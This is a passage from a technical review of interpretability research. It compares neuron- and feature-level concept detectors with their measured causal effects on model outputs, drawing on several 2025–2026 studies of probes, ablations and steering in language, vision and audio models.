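Here α is the strength of the concept and β is the strength of an unrelated distractor. A good detector has to respond to α but not β, so its direction must be at a right angle to the distractor's.

The earlier example of two neurons fits this model. The first neuron's activation is the sentence's length, plus 2 if the subject is plural, and the second neuron's activation is the length alone. The signal direction is (1, 0), because making the subject plural changes only the first neuron's activation. The distractor direction is (1, 1), because a longer sentence raises both activations equally. The best detector is (1, −1), which is at a right angle to the distractor.

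Suppose the output equals the second neuron's activation. Whether the subject is singular or plural has no effect on it. But moving the activations one unit along the detector's direction lowers the second neuron's activation, and therefore the output, by 1. An experimenter who did this would conclude that plural subjects suppress the output, when the experiment actually changed the encoded sentence length.

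Given a good detector, a researcher can estimate the encoding direction from data:

encoding direction = covariance(activations, detector's score) / variance(detector's score)

This gives each neuron's slope, which is how much its activation rises when the score rises by one. If length and number are unrelated, the slopes are 1 and 0, which recovers (1, 0). When concepts exclude one another, as "car" and "tree" do for one patch of an image, their scores are correlated and the formula gives a wrong estimate. Doumanoglou and colleagues fix this by using only patches that contain the concept. In artificial data with known directions, the corrected estimate matched those directions.

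They also checked the pairs in real networks. They took an image with the concept, altered its pixels to raise the detector's score, and recorded how the network's activations changed. About 90% of the encoding directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with this change.

Measuring a concept's contribution to a class then takes both directions:

contribution = (class weights · encoding direction) × (score on this patch − baseline score)

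The detector supplies the score. The encoding direction determines how much each unit of that score adds to the class's logit.

Doumanoglou and colleagues compared three sets of directions in ResNet-18, and the set that best detected nameable concepts had the least influence on the classifier's output. Their learned detectors had an average precision of about 0.82, compared with 0.69 for the network's own channels and 0.25 for principal components, which are the directions of greatest variation. The influence scores were 0.61, 0.69 and 0.74 respectively. The researchers describe interpretability and influence as somewhat negatively correlated, but the evidence for a general rule is thin. In EfficientNet and Inception-v3, the influence scores differed by only 0.01 or 0.02, and in VGG16 the most interpretable directions also had the most influence. The influence measure also averages over all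 output classes, which favours directions that affect many classes at once.

### What observed activations leave open

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved a theorem about the gap between detection and effect, for sparse-autoencoder features instead of neurons. Researchers usually find these features by looking at how their activations vary with the model's behaviour, and then use the features by adding or removing them.

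Their first result is that activations and outputs alone don't determine what such a change will do. Take two neurons and two prompts:

| | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Prompt 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The output could equal the first activation, or it could equal the first activation plus 5 × (second activation − 2). Both formulas give the same outputs on the two prompts because the second activation is 2 on both. Raising the second activation by one changes the output by 0 under the first formula and by 5 under the second. Replacing the 5 with another number can give an effect of any size and either sign. Any statistic computed from these activations and outputs, such as a correlation, a difference in averages or a probe weight, has the same value in all these cases.

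More prompts help only if they vary the activations in the direction of the intended change. Guo and colleagues compare prompts only within groups that share a task, an answer and a length, and no group has more than 11 prompts. Such a group varies the activations in at most ten directions out of thousands. More than 99.9% of an added feature's length typically lay outside those directions. A larger and more varied sample would cover more directions, so the size of the problem depends partly on this design. The problem disappears with access to the model's weights, because one backward pass computes the gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity in every direction.

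### Three sources of the gap

The second result compares two predictions for the same change. One comes from a linear probe that predicts the model's output from a feature. If the output is on average 0.5 higher when the feature is one unit stronger, the probe implies that adding one unit will raise the output by 0.5. The other is the first-order effect, which is the change multiplied by the gradient and averaged over prompts. This is the gradient score used earlier to estimate total effects, except that here a positive value means that the change raises the output. Guo and colleagues prove that the difference always splits exactly into three parts:

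probe's prediction − first-order effect = curvature + omitted variables − covariance of change and sensitivity

They give an example in which each part accounts for the whole gap:

| Activations | Output | Change | Probe implies | First-order effect | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1 | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | Curvature |
| Two neurons, both equal to X | Second neuron | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | Omitted variables |
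| 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | Covariance |

Curvature can make a probe's slope differ from the gradient, because the probe fits a straight line through the observed points, while the gradient is the slope at each point. For example, the curve x³ passes through (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The line between those points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both.

Omitted variables are other neurons, or other positions in the text, that vary together with the one under study. In the table's example, the activations are H = (X, X) and the output is the second one. The calculation goes as follows:

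1. The probe uses only the first neuron. Its activation always equals the output, so the slope is 1 and the probe implies that adding 1 to this neuron raises the output by 1.
2. The output depends only on the second neuron, so the gradient is (0, 1).
3. The change is (1, 0). Its dot product with the gradient is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, so the effect is 0.
4. In the data, whenever the first neuron rises by 1, the second does too, a joint movement of (1, 1). The change leaves out (0, 1) of this movement, and the dot product of (0, 1) with the gradient is 1, which is the entire gap.

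The joint movement in step 4 comes from the same covariance formula as the encoding direction. The example is also the case of C and its copy E, where E scores perfectly but has no effect. More prompts can't correct the error as long as the two neurons are always equal.

The covariance part arises when the change in activation varies from prompt to prompt, as it does in ablation. Setting a neuron to zero changes its activation a lot where it is very active and not at all where it is already inactive. If the output is also more sensitive where the neuron is active, multiplying the average change by the average gradient understates the first-order effect. In the table's example, the change is 0 on one prompt and −2 on the other, while the gradient is 0 and 1. Multiplying the averages gives −0.5, but the average of the products is −1.

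In the last example, setting the activation to zero changes the output by 0 on one prompt and by −1 on the other, for an average change of −0.5. The probe's prediction happens to be correct here, while the first-order effect is twice as large as the actual change. The theorem explains why the two predictions differ, but only an actual intervention can show which is closer.

### Predictions against real interventions

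Guo and colleagues ran those interventions in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks such as naming a country's language or adding two numbers. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer. They chose features using FDFI, a statistical method that ranks features by how well their activations predict the output, while accounting for correlations between features. This gave 756 feature-task pairs.

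The median first-order effect of adding one unit of a feature was between 2.8% and 4.6% of the probe's coefficient, depending on the model. Noise in the coefficients could produce a gap, but a smaller one. In simulations where the true coefficient and the true effect were equal, the median ratio was typically 6.7% to 22.6%, and none of 20,000 runs gave a ratio as low as the observed ratio in any model. Curvature and omitted variables were each about as large as the coefficient itself.

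For small changes, the gradient matched the real effect almost perfectly, with a median ratio between 1.000 and 1.001. This mostly confirms that the calculation is correct, because a gradient is by definition accurate for tiny changes, and these changes altered the answer's probability by less than a tenth of a percent. Removing a feature entirely is a harder test. The gradient correctly predicted whether removing it would make the answer more or less likely in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe.

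The probe scores worse than random guessing because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe uses only the last position of the prompt, so it predicts no change when a feature is inactive there, while the ablation removes the feature from every position but the first. Of the 331 feature–task pairs where both methods predicted more than a negligible average effect, they agreed on its direction in 217, about two thirds. A probe that uses the average over all positions rarely predicts zero, but its predictions were still roughly 3 to 18 times the first-order effect.

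One example is the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which Gemma-2-9B continues with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Removing the feature that FDFI ranked first raised this probability to 0.353, while removing the feature it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The gradient closely predicted both results. The example was chosen after the overall results were known and was the only case that met the selection criteria, so it illustrates the difference but doesn't show how common it is.

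They also compared ways of choosing up to ten features per task. In all 28 combinations of model and task, removing the sets chosen by gradient had a larger average effect on new prompts than removing those chosen by correlation, by a rank test or by probe coefficient. Removing the gradient sets also had a larger effect than removing FDFI's sets in 23 of the 28 combinations, but the average difference was not statistically reliable. A careful statistical search can therefore find influential features, even if its scores don't measure their effects.

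The theorem applies directly to neurons. It covers any change along a fixed direction, even if the size of the change varies between prompts, and removing a neuron subtracts its output weights multiplied by its activation. The percentages may not apply to neurons, because sparse features are inactive at most positions, which is why the probe so often predicted zero, whereas neurons with smooth nonlinearities are seldom exactly zero. The experiments also covered only one layer per model. The theorem applies less directly to a probe for a concept label, because its probes predict the model's own output, and the label may be unrelated to that output even on ordinary text.

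The gradient's predictions are less accurate for larger changes. Guo and colleagues added each feature in multiples of its highest activation on the test prompts. When they added an amount equal to that maximum, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half its own value for 4% to 24% of the pairs chosen by FDFI. At five times the maximum, it was off by that much for 65% to 74% of the pairs, although it was still closer than the probe's coefficient for at least 95%.

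The gradient also became worse at identifying the most influential feature as the change grew. It ranked the feature with the largest response per unit first in all 28 combinations of model and task when the change was one standard deviation, in 16 at the maximum activation, and in 5 at five times the maximum. Choosing at random would be right in about 3. A researcher who plans a change as large as five times the maximum therefore has to run it on the model.

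## What happened when both methods were applied to the same neurons

Comparing the two methods directly requires two scores for each neuron, one from concept labels and one from the model's output. At least five studies from 2025 and 2026 have both, but only one, on elliptic curves, scores MLP neurons by their full activation.

### Twenty neurons and the rank of a curve

Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained small transformers to classify elliptic curves as rank 0 or rank 1. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many solutions in rational numbers, while a curve of rank 1 has infinitely many. The model's input is 128 numbers, called Frobenius traces, which depend on how many solutions the equation has modulo each prime. Konda used 62,298 curves and trained 50 copies of the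 model, which classified about 99% of held-out curves correctly. The neuron analysis covers only the copy whose predictions were most typical.

This model suits the comparison because it has two layers and two output logits. Konda studied the 512 neurons in the second layer's MLP block. No later layer processes their output, so their direct contribution to logit(rank 0) − logit(rank 1) is also their total effect, apart from any normalisation.

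Konda first ranked the neurons by the absolute standardised mean difference between the two kinds of curve and trained a logistic probe on the top ones. With 20 neurons, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.992. Konda then ranked the neurons by the absolute size of their per-unit weights on the logit difference, multiplied the top neurons' activations by the model's own weights, and summed the results. With 20 neurons, this sum reached an AUROC of 0.956.

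The abstract attributes both figures to the same neurons, but in the method section Konda describes selecting two sets of 20 separately. The ten neurons with the largest weights are all outside the 100 that best separate the ranks, so the two sets can share at most ten neurons.

The comparison doesn't establish Konda's conclusion that the model's readout is suboptimal, meaning that its weights extract less information than the neurons contain. The probe had better-separating neurons and newly fitted weights, and either advantage could explain the gap. Training fitted the model's weights to all 512 neurons together, so there is no reason to expect them to be the best weights for any 20. The complete model reaches an AUROC of at least 0.999 on every part of the test set, which is higher than the probe's. Its own weights also make good use of the 20 best-separating neurons, which contribute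 an average of 9.71 to the logit difference on rank-0 curves and 1.19 on rank-1 curves.

The neurons with the five largest weights had AUROCs between 0.501 and 0.507. A neuron that is inactive on nearly every curve would have an AUROC in this range regardless of its weight, because it would contribute zero for nearly all curves in both groups. Chen and colleagues found a similar mismatch between the size of individual weights and their importance in image classifiers.

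Adding the sixth neuron, N199, raised the AUROC from chance to 0.883. N199 is one of the ten neurons that rank below 100th for separating the curves, so a neuron with a low rank on that list can still carry information. In a model trained for a single task, hundreds of neurons may separate the classes to some degree. The two methods' AUROCs converge at about 200 neurons.

The sign of a neuron's weight shows which rank it pushes towards, which neither AUROC shows. Of the 20 best-separating neurons, 17 are more active on rank-0 curves and three on rank-1 curves. Fourteen of the 17 push towards rank 0 and the other three towards rank 1. All three rank-1 neurons push towards rank 0, like neuron D in the invented example. The six neurons that push away from the rank on which they are more active have small weights, at most 0.27 in absolute size, compared with up to 0.83 for the other 14. When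 Konda ablated one of the rank-1 neurons, the logit difference fell by only 0.026 on the curves where it is active. So none of the 20 neurons is both more active on rank-1 curves and pushes towards rank 1, and in this circuit rank 1 corresponds to a small total.

The label-based ranking led to an unusually clear explanation of one neuron, N99. The input to its nonlinearity is close to a weighted sum of the traces, and the weights almost match (correlation 0.952) those of the Mestre–Nagao sum, a formula mathematicians already used to estimate rank. The evidence came from a separate regression on the model's inputs, which is not part of either ranking.

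*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. When applied to an entire intermediate layer, the model's final classification head had an AUROC of 0.111, while a new probe fitted to that layer reached 0.977. The head ranked the jets almost backwards because later layers normally change the direction of the signal before the head receives it. A model's own output weights can therefore score poorly on a layer that contains the relevant information if that information still needs processing.

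### Ablation against information gain

In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) ablated neurons instead of using their output weights. Each prompt contains a short record with a website's domain name and IP address, and the model has to copy one of the two. They use "neuron" to mean one number in an attention head's output.

They first removed whole heads, one at a time, and kept those that mattered more for this task than for three controls. The controls asked for the website's category, for the meaning of "IP", or for the answer to a sum. After a further check for heads that respond to network vocabulary alone, between one and nine heads remained in each of five models. Within these heads they ranked every neuron twice:

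- By ablation, they set the neuron to zero at every position and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct answer's first token.
- By information gain, they sorted the neuron's activations at the last position into eight equally filled bins and measured how well the bin predicts whether the prompt asks for network information or for a sum.

Kadir and colleagues then trained a detector on the neuron that ranked first by ablation. They didn't retrain the detectors on the new data in the table, which come from a different source.

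| Model | Heads kept | Same top neuron in both rankings? | AUROC, top neuron by ablation | AUROC, random neuron in the same head | New data, single neuron | New data, whole heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9 | Yes | 1.000 | 0.727 | 0.535 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 | No, different heads | 1.000 | 0.680 | 0.285 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | No | 0.665 | 0.633 | 0.422 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5 | No, same head | 1.000 | 0.748 | 0.866 | 0.995 |
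| Gemma-4-E2B | 2 | No, same head | 0.969 | 0.675 | 0.463 | 0.971 |

The two methods rank the same neuron first in only one model, but they agree more than this suggests. In four of the five models, the neuron that ablation ranked first also separates the familiar prompts almost perfectly. The information-gain label is easy to predict, since a neuron only has to distinguish a record and a question about it from a bare sum. Several neurons may reach or nearly reach the maximum of one bit, in which case which of them ranks first is partly arbitrary.

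Qwen3-8B is the exception. The neuron that ranks highest by ablation is hardly a better detector than a random one, although the whole head is a perfect detector on familiar data. Kadir and colleagues infer that the signal in this model is spread over most of the head's 128 dimensions, but at least two other explanations are possible.

The ablation ranking may be mostly noise, because Qwen3-8B is almost certain of the correct answer and gives it a log-probability of about −0.0001. If removing a neuron lowered only the correct token's logit by a full unit, the logit difference would fall by that full unit, but the log-probability would fall by less than 0.0002.

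The choice of coordinates may also matter. Each MLP neuron passes through its own nonlinearity, but the coordinates of a standard attention head's output don't, so they are arbitrary. A signal along one direction could therefore look concentrated in a single "neuron" in one model and spread over 128 in another.

### Single-neuron detectors on new data

The new data were 500 internet records from CAIDA, a research group that maps the internet, and 500 trivia questions without a record. All five detectors built from whole heads still worked well. Of the single-neuron detectors, only the one in Gemma-4-E4B remained useful, and three did worse than chance.

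An AUROC of 0.285 means that the trivia question gets the higher score in 71.5% of pairs. This can easily happen with one neuron. If its activation is about 0 on sums, 2 on network records and 4 on trivia questions, a detector trained on sums and records learns that higher activation means "network", and then ranks every trivia question above every record. Kadir and colleagues changed both the records and the negatives, so the results don't show which change caused the failures. A detector that uses a whole head can give weight to other numbers that distinguish trivia from records.

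Vaddi and Vaddi saw a similar drop when they moved hallucination probes between domains, but the meaning of their labels also changed. Here the label stayed the same, so this is cleaner evidence that a neuron can pass a yes-or-no test on one dataset and fail it on another.

The whole-head detectors also have weaknesses, which the CAIDA results partly hide. The Gemma detectors flagged 16% to 17% of the trivia questions. They also flagged every IP address question that came without a record, so they seem to depend on the wording. In a small test with ordinary text such as emails and server logs, the five models' detectors flagged all 25 positive cases but correctly rejected only 12 of 25 negative ones. Four of the five flagged a question about a flight's gate number. The detectors may respond whenever the model is about to copy any short item from its context.

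Kadir and colleagues also found that heads can affect an answer even when the detector built on them doesn't flag the prompt. They added a new field to the records, the number of seconds for which a computer may store the address, and asked for its value. In Gemma-4-E4B, the detector flagged none of the 200 prompts that asked for this value. But when the researchers copied the heads' outputs into a prompt that asked for the website's category instead, the log-probability of the correct number of seconds rose by 2.54, compared with 0.09 for random heads. The heads carry this value, but the resulting activations fall on the wrong side of the boundary that the detector learned from addresses and domain names.

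### Control over a diagnosis

A yes-or-no statistic can also identify neurons that affect the output. In *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied language models that accept speech as well as text. The models received recordings or transcripts of older adults describing a picture of a kitchen and had to choose between "cognitively healthy" and "cognitively impaired", with the options presented in both orders.

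The researchers selected MLP neurons in four steps:

1. Take 15 recordings of healthy speakers and 15 of impaired speakers, all of which the model already classifies correctly and with some confidence.
2. Count a neuron as firing at a position if its gate, one of the two factors that make up its activation, is positive.
3. Compute the share of positions at which the neuron fires, separately for the two groups.
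4. Keep the 0.5% of neurons with the largest difference for each class, as a "healthy" set and an "impaired" set.

One such group in Kimi-Audio has 2,652 neurons. Zhao and colleagues set each group to zero and compared the effect with that of 20 random groups with the same number of neurons in every layer. They tested 24 groups in the five models, out of eight, that met their conditions for reliable answers. Seven groups, from three models, had a significant effect in the expected direction. In Kimi-Audio, setting one "healthy" group to zero changed 88% of the correct "healthy" answers to "impaired", compared with 16% for random groups.

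The four strongest groups shifted the log-odds of the answer by 1.6 to 2.6, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 5 to 13. Random groups shifted them by at most 0.17 on average. The table gives more detail on the four strongest groups. The offset share is the fraction of the change that one constant for all recordings can explain.

| Model and group | Change in probability of "impaired" | Same, neurons removed only at the last position | Offset share | Change in the answer's AUROC |
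|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio, "healthy" | +0.267 | +0.014 | 91% | −0.059 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5, "impaired" (speech) | −0.212 | +0.009 | 89% | −0.040 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5, "impaired" (speech and transcript) | −0.253 | +0.017 | 89% | +0.001 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, "healthy" | +0.141 | Not tested | 61% | 0.000 |

Removing the neurons only at the last position had almost no effect, so the direct formula would have missed them. They act at earlier positions, most strongly at the question and answer options that follow the recording, and later layers carry their effect to the last position.

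The ablations mainly made one answer more likely for all speakers and hardly changed the order of the recordings from least to most impaired. In this respect, the groups of neurons resemble neuron B more than neuron C. This may be partly because the ablations set activations to zero. If a neuron fires at 60% of positions for healthy speakers and 50% for impaired ones, zeroing it mostly removes activity common to both. Zhao and colleagues also tried moving the activations towards their average for one class, which is closer to the difference they had used to select these neurons. In the conditions used for selection, this did no better than random changes of the same size.

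To test how much diagnostic information the neurons carried, the researchers trained linear probes on their activations. Probes on the selected neurons reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with 0.67 to 0.84 for the models' own answers. But probes on random groups of the same size, or on all neurons, did about as well. A classifier that used only word counts from the transcripts reached 0.91, so the probes' high scores mostly reflect how easy these recordings are to separate. With only eight neurons, probes on the selected neurons scored an average of 0.118 higher than probes on random ones, but no comparison at a single group size remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

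The neurons that control the answer are therefore not especially necessary for predicting the diagnosis. Guo and colleagues' theorem shows that activation statistics can't determine what an ablation will do, but they can still help identify influential neurons. Identifying them was easier here because Zhao and colleagues used only recordings on which the diagnosis and the model's answer agreed. A neuron whose activation differs between the two groups may follow the answer the model is about to give rather than the speaker's health. Even so, 17 of the 24 groups did not pass.

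Two further checks support the ablation results. Zhao and colleagues compared the eight strongest groups with groups that were about equally active, which is a harder test than comparing them with randomly chosen groups, and six of the eight passed. Three of the four groups in the table also had significant effects on a second collection of recordings, made remotely and decades after the first. The main test set had only 107 recordings.

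Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, found that removing activations can reduce accuracy much more in one model than in another, even when probes are accurate on both. They trained probes on residual stream activations to predict whether a model would answer a question about an image correctly, then removed the activations that a sparse probe had selected. Probes reached an AUROC above 0.95 on both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL. Removing the top five activations lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy at identifying objects by 8.3 percentage points. Qwen2-VL lost at most one point, even when the researchers destroyed about half of the activations in the layer where the signal was strongest.

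### Steering a personality reading and the answer

In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada changed neurons and looked at the model's answer, as the audio study did, but they also looked at a probe. They gave the model the 60 statements of a personality questionnaire and asked it to name which of five traits, such as extraversion, each statement belongs to.

For each trait, they ranked the MLP neurons of Llama 3 8B by average precision and selected the top 30%. They raised the neurons for a target trait to the 99th percentile of their activations on statements about that trait. At the same time, they lowered the neurons for the correct trait to the 1st percentile of their activations on other statements. They counted a success when the label changed from the correct trait to the target.

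For some traits, the probe's reading changed to the target in over 80% of cases. The model's own answer changed to the target in at most about 50% of cases, and often changed to extraversion when the target was agreeableness or negative emotionality. Suppressing neurons without boosting others mainly scattered the probe's readings across the wrong traits. The target received about a quarter as many readings as the other three wrong traits combined, slightly below the one-third expected by chance.

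The two success rates come from different experiments, though. For the probe, Harada and Hamada changed neurons in layer 16 and read the residual stream at that layer, so little or nothing in between could counteract the change. They also tested only statements that the probe had classified correctly. For the answer, they changed neurons throughout the model. When they changed only layer 16, the answer almost never moved to the target. The two layer 16 results are more comparable, and the gap between them is larger than the gap between the headline figures.

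One would expect some gap of this kind because a linear probe's score changes in proportion to the change in activation, while the model's answer depends on the 15 or so layers that follow. Palit and colleagues also found features that changed a probe's score but not the next word.

It is less clear that the chosen neurons affect the answers more than other neurons would. They make up 30 per cent of the model, roughly 138,000 neurons, and were ranked on only 60 statements, 12 for each trait. Forcing the same number of random neurons to extreme values might also change many answers. Cavus and colleagues compared against random neurons in their diagnostics for hallucination neurons, but Harada and Hamada report no such comparison. Harada and Hamada's task also measures whether the model can name a trait, not whether its own writing shows that trait.

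### Features that respond to a concept and features that produce it

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each unit a score for its input side and another for its output side. The units are sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 100 random features from each layer. For every feature, the researchers projected its output vector onto the vocabulary and listed the 20 tokens it most promotes. Both scores use this list:

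input score = share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on the list

output score = increase in (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

Arad and colleagues measured the output score for the highest-ranked token on the list. They did this on the neutral prompt "In my experience," by adding ten times the highest feature activation on that prompt.

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the model, features typically had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, they typically had high output scores and input scores near zero. In the layers between, both scores were low. A feature in layer 8 that responds to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22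 that promotes "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

A feature with an input score of zero may still detect something. The "hair" feature could be active on words that often come before "hair", which the score would miss because those words aren't on the list of promoted tokens. The same feature might get an excellent AUROC on a test with labels for "the next word is likely to be 'hair'". The input score measures whether a feature responds to the words it promotes, which is a narrower question than whether it encodes a concept.

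The output score is more useful. To test it, Arad and colleagues amplified features while the model continued 50 short prompts, and counted how many listed tokens appeared in the next 20. The average count was about 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The test is partly circular because the output score and the count use the same list of tokens.

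AxBench, a public benchmark for steering methods, avoids the circularity by scoring whether the text contains the intended concept, is fluent and follows the instructions. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement on it over earlier published results. In their own runs, the score rose from 0.293 without a filter to 0.546 with the best filter in layer 20 (an 86% improvement), and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31 (21%), so part of the reported gain comes from something other than the filtering.

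A few features had both high input scores and high output scores, and they were not ideal for steering either. One feature whose top token was "contact" made the model write "lenses" over and over. Features with high input scores tended to produce words that commonly occur next to their top tokens instead of the tokens themselves.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) measured how much the components of a vision transformer contribute to each class, and reports a related split in late layers. Activations separate the classes better with depth, but the most strongly active features come to contribute negatively to the correct class.

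### Comparing the five designs

The studies differ in what they score, how many units they change at once and what they count as an effect.

| Study | Units | Size of group | Score from inputs or labels | Score from the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Konda | MLP neurons | 20 of 512 | Standardised mean difference | Size of output weights |
| Kadir and colleagues | Numbers in an attention head's output | 1 | Information gain | Loss of log-probability at zero |
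| Zhao and colleagues | MLP neurons, read at the gate | 0.5% of the model | Difference in firing frequency | Shift in the answer at zero |
| Harada and Hamada | MLP neurons before the nonlinearity | 30% of a layer or the model | Average precision | Changed answers at extreme activations |
| Arad and colleagues | Sparse-autoencoder features | 1 | Activating tokens that the feature also promotes | Gain in probability when amplified |

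In the three studies of elliptic curves, cognitive impairment and personality, the concept label is also the answer the model has to give. This makes the methods more likely to agree, because a neuron that helps produce an answer will usually activate differently on inputs with different answers. The remaining disagreements are therefore hard to attribute to testing a concept the model had no reason to use. These studies also provide little evidence about concepts unrelated to the task.

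The positive and negative results are hard to compare because the studies tested different numbers of neurons at once. Zhao and colleagues never tested whether a single neuron from their groups matters, and Kadir and colleagues never removed several neurons of a head together. Redundancy would produce both large effects for thousands of neurons and small effects for one, so the studies could disagree about "the influential neurons" even in the same model.

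The interventions also put the models in different states, so a low output score in one design doesn't imply a low score in another. Setting a neuron to zero can change it a little or a lot, depending on its normal value. Setting 138,000 neurons to their 99th-percentile activations at once may be very unusual, even though each activation is normal for its neuron. Ten times the highest activation is far outside the normal range, where Guo and colleagues found that the effects of small changes no longer predict the response.

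Only two of the studies tested their neurons on data from a second source. In one, most detectors made from single neurons failed on the new data. In the other, which measured the effects of ablating thousands of neurons, most of the strongest effects persisted. Because the studies differed in how many neurons they used, these results don't show that ablation effects generally transfer better than detection.

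The most direct comparison would be to score every neuron in a model by both methods and report how closely the two full rankings agree. Arad and colleagues come closest, but they scored features instead of neurons, and their input score uses no concept labels. Kadir and colleagues ranked every neuron in their selected heads both ways, but compared only the top neuron in each ranking.
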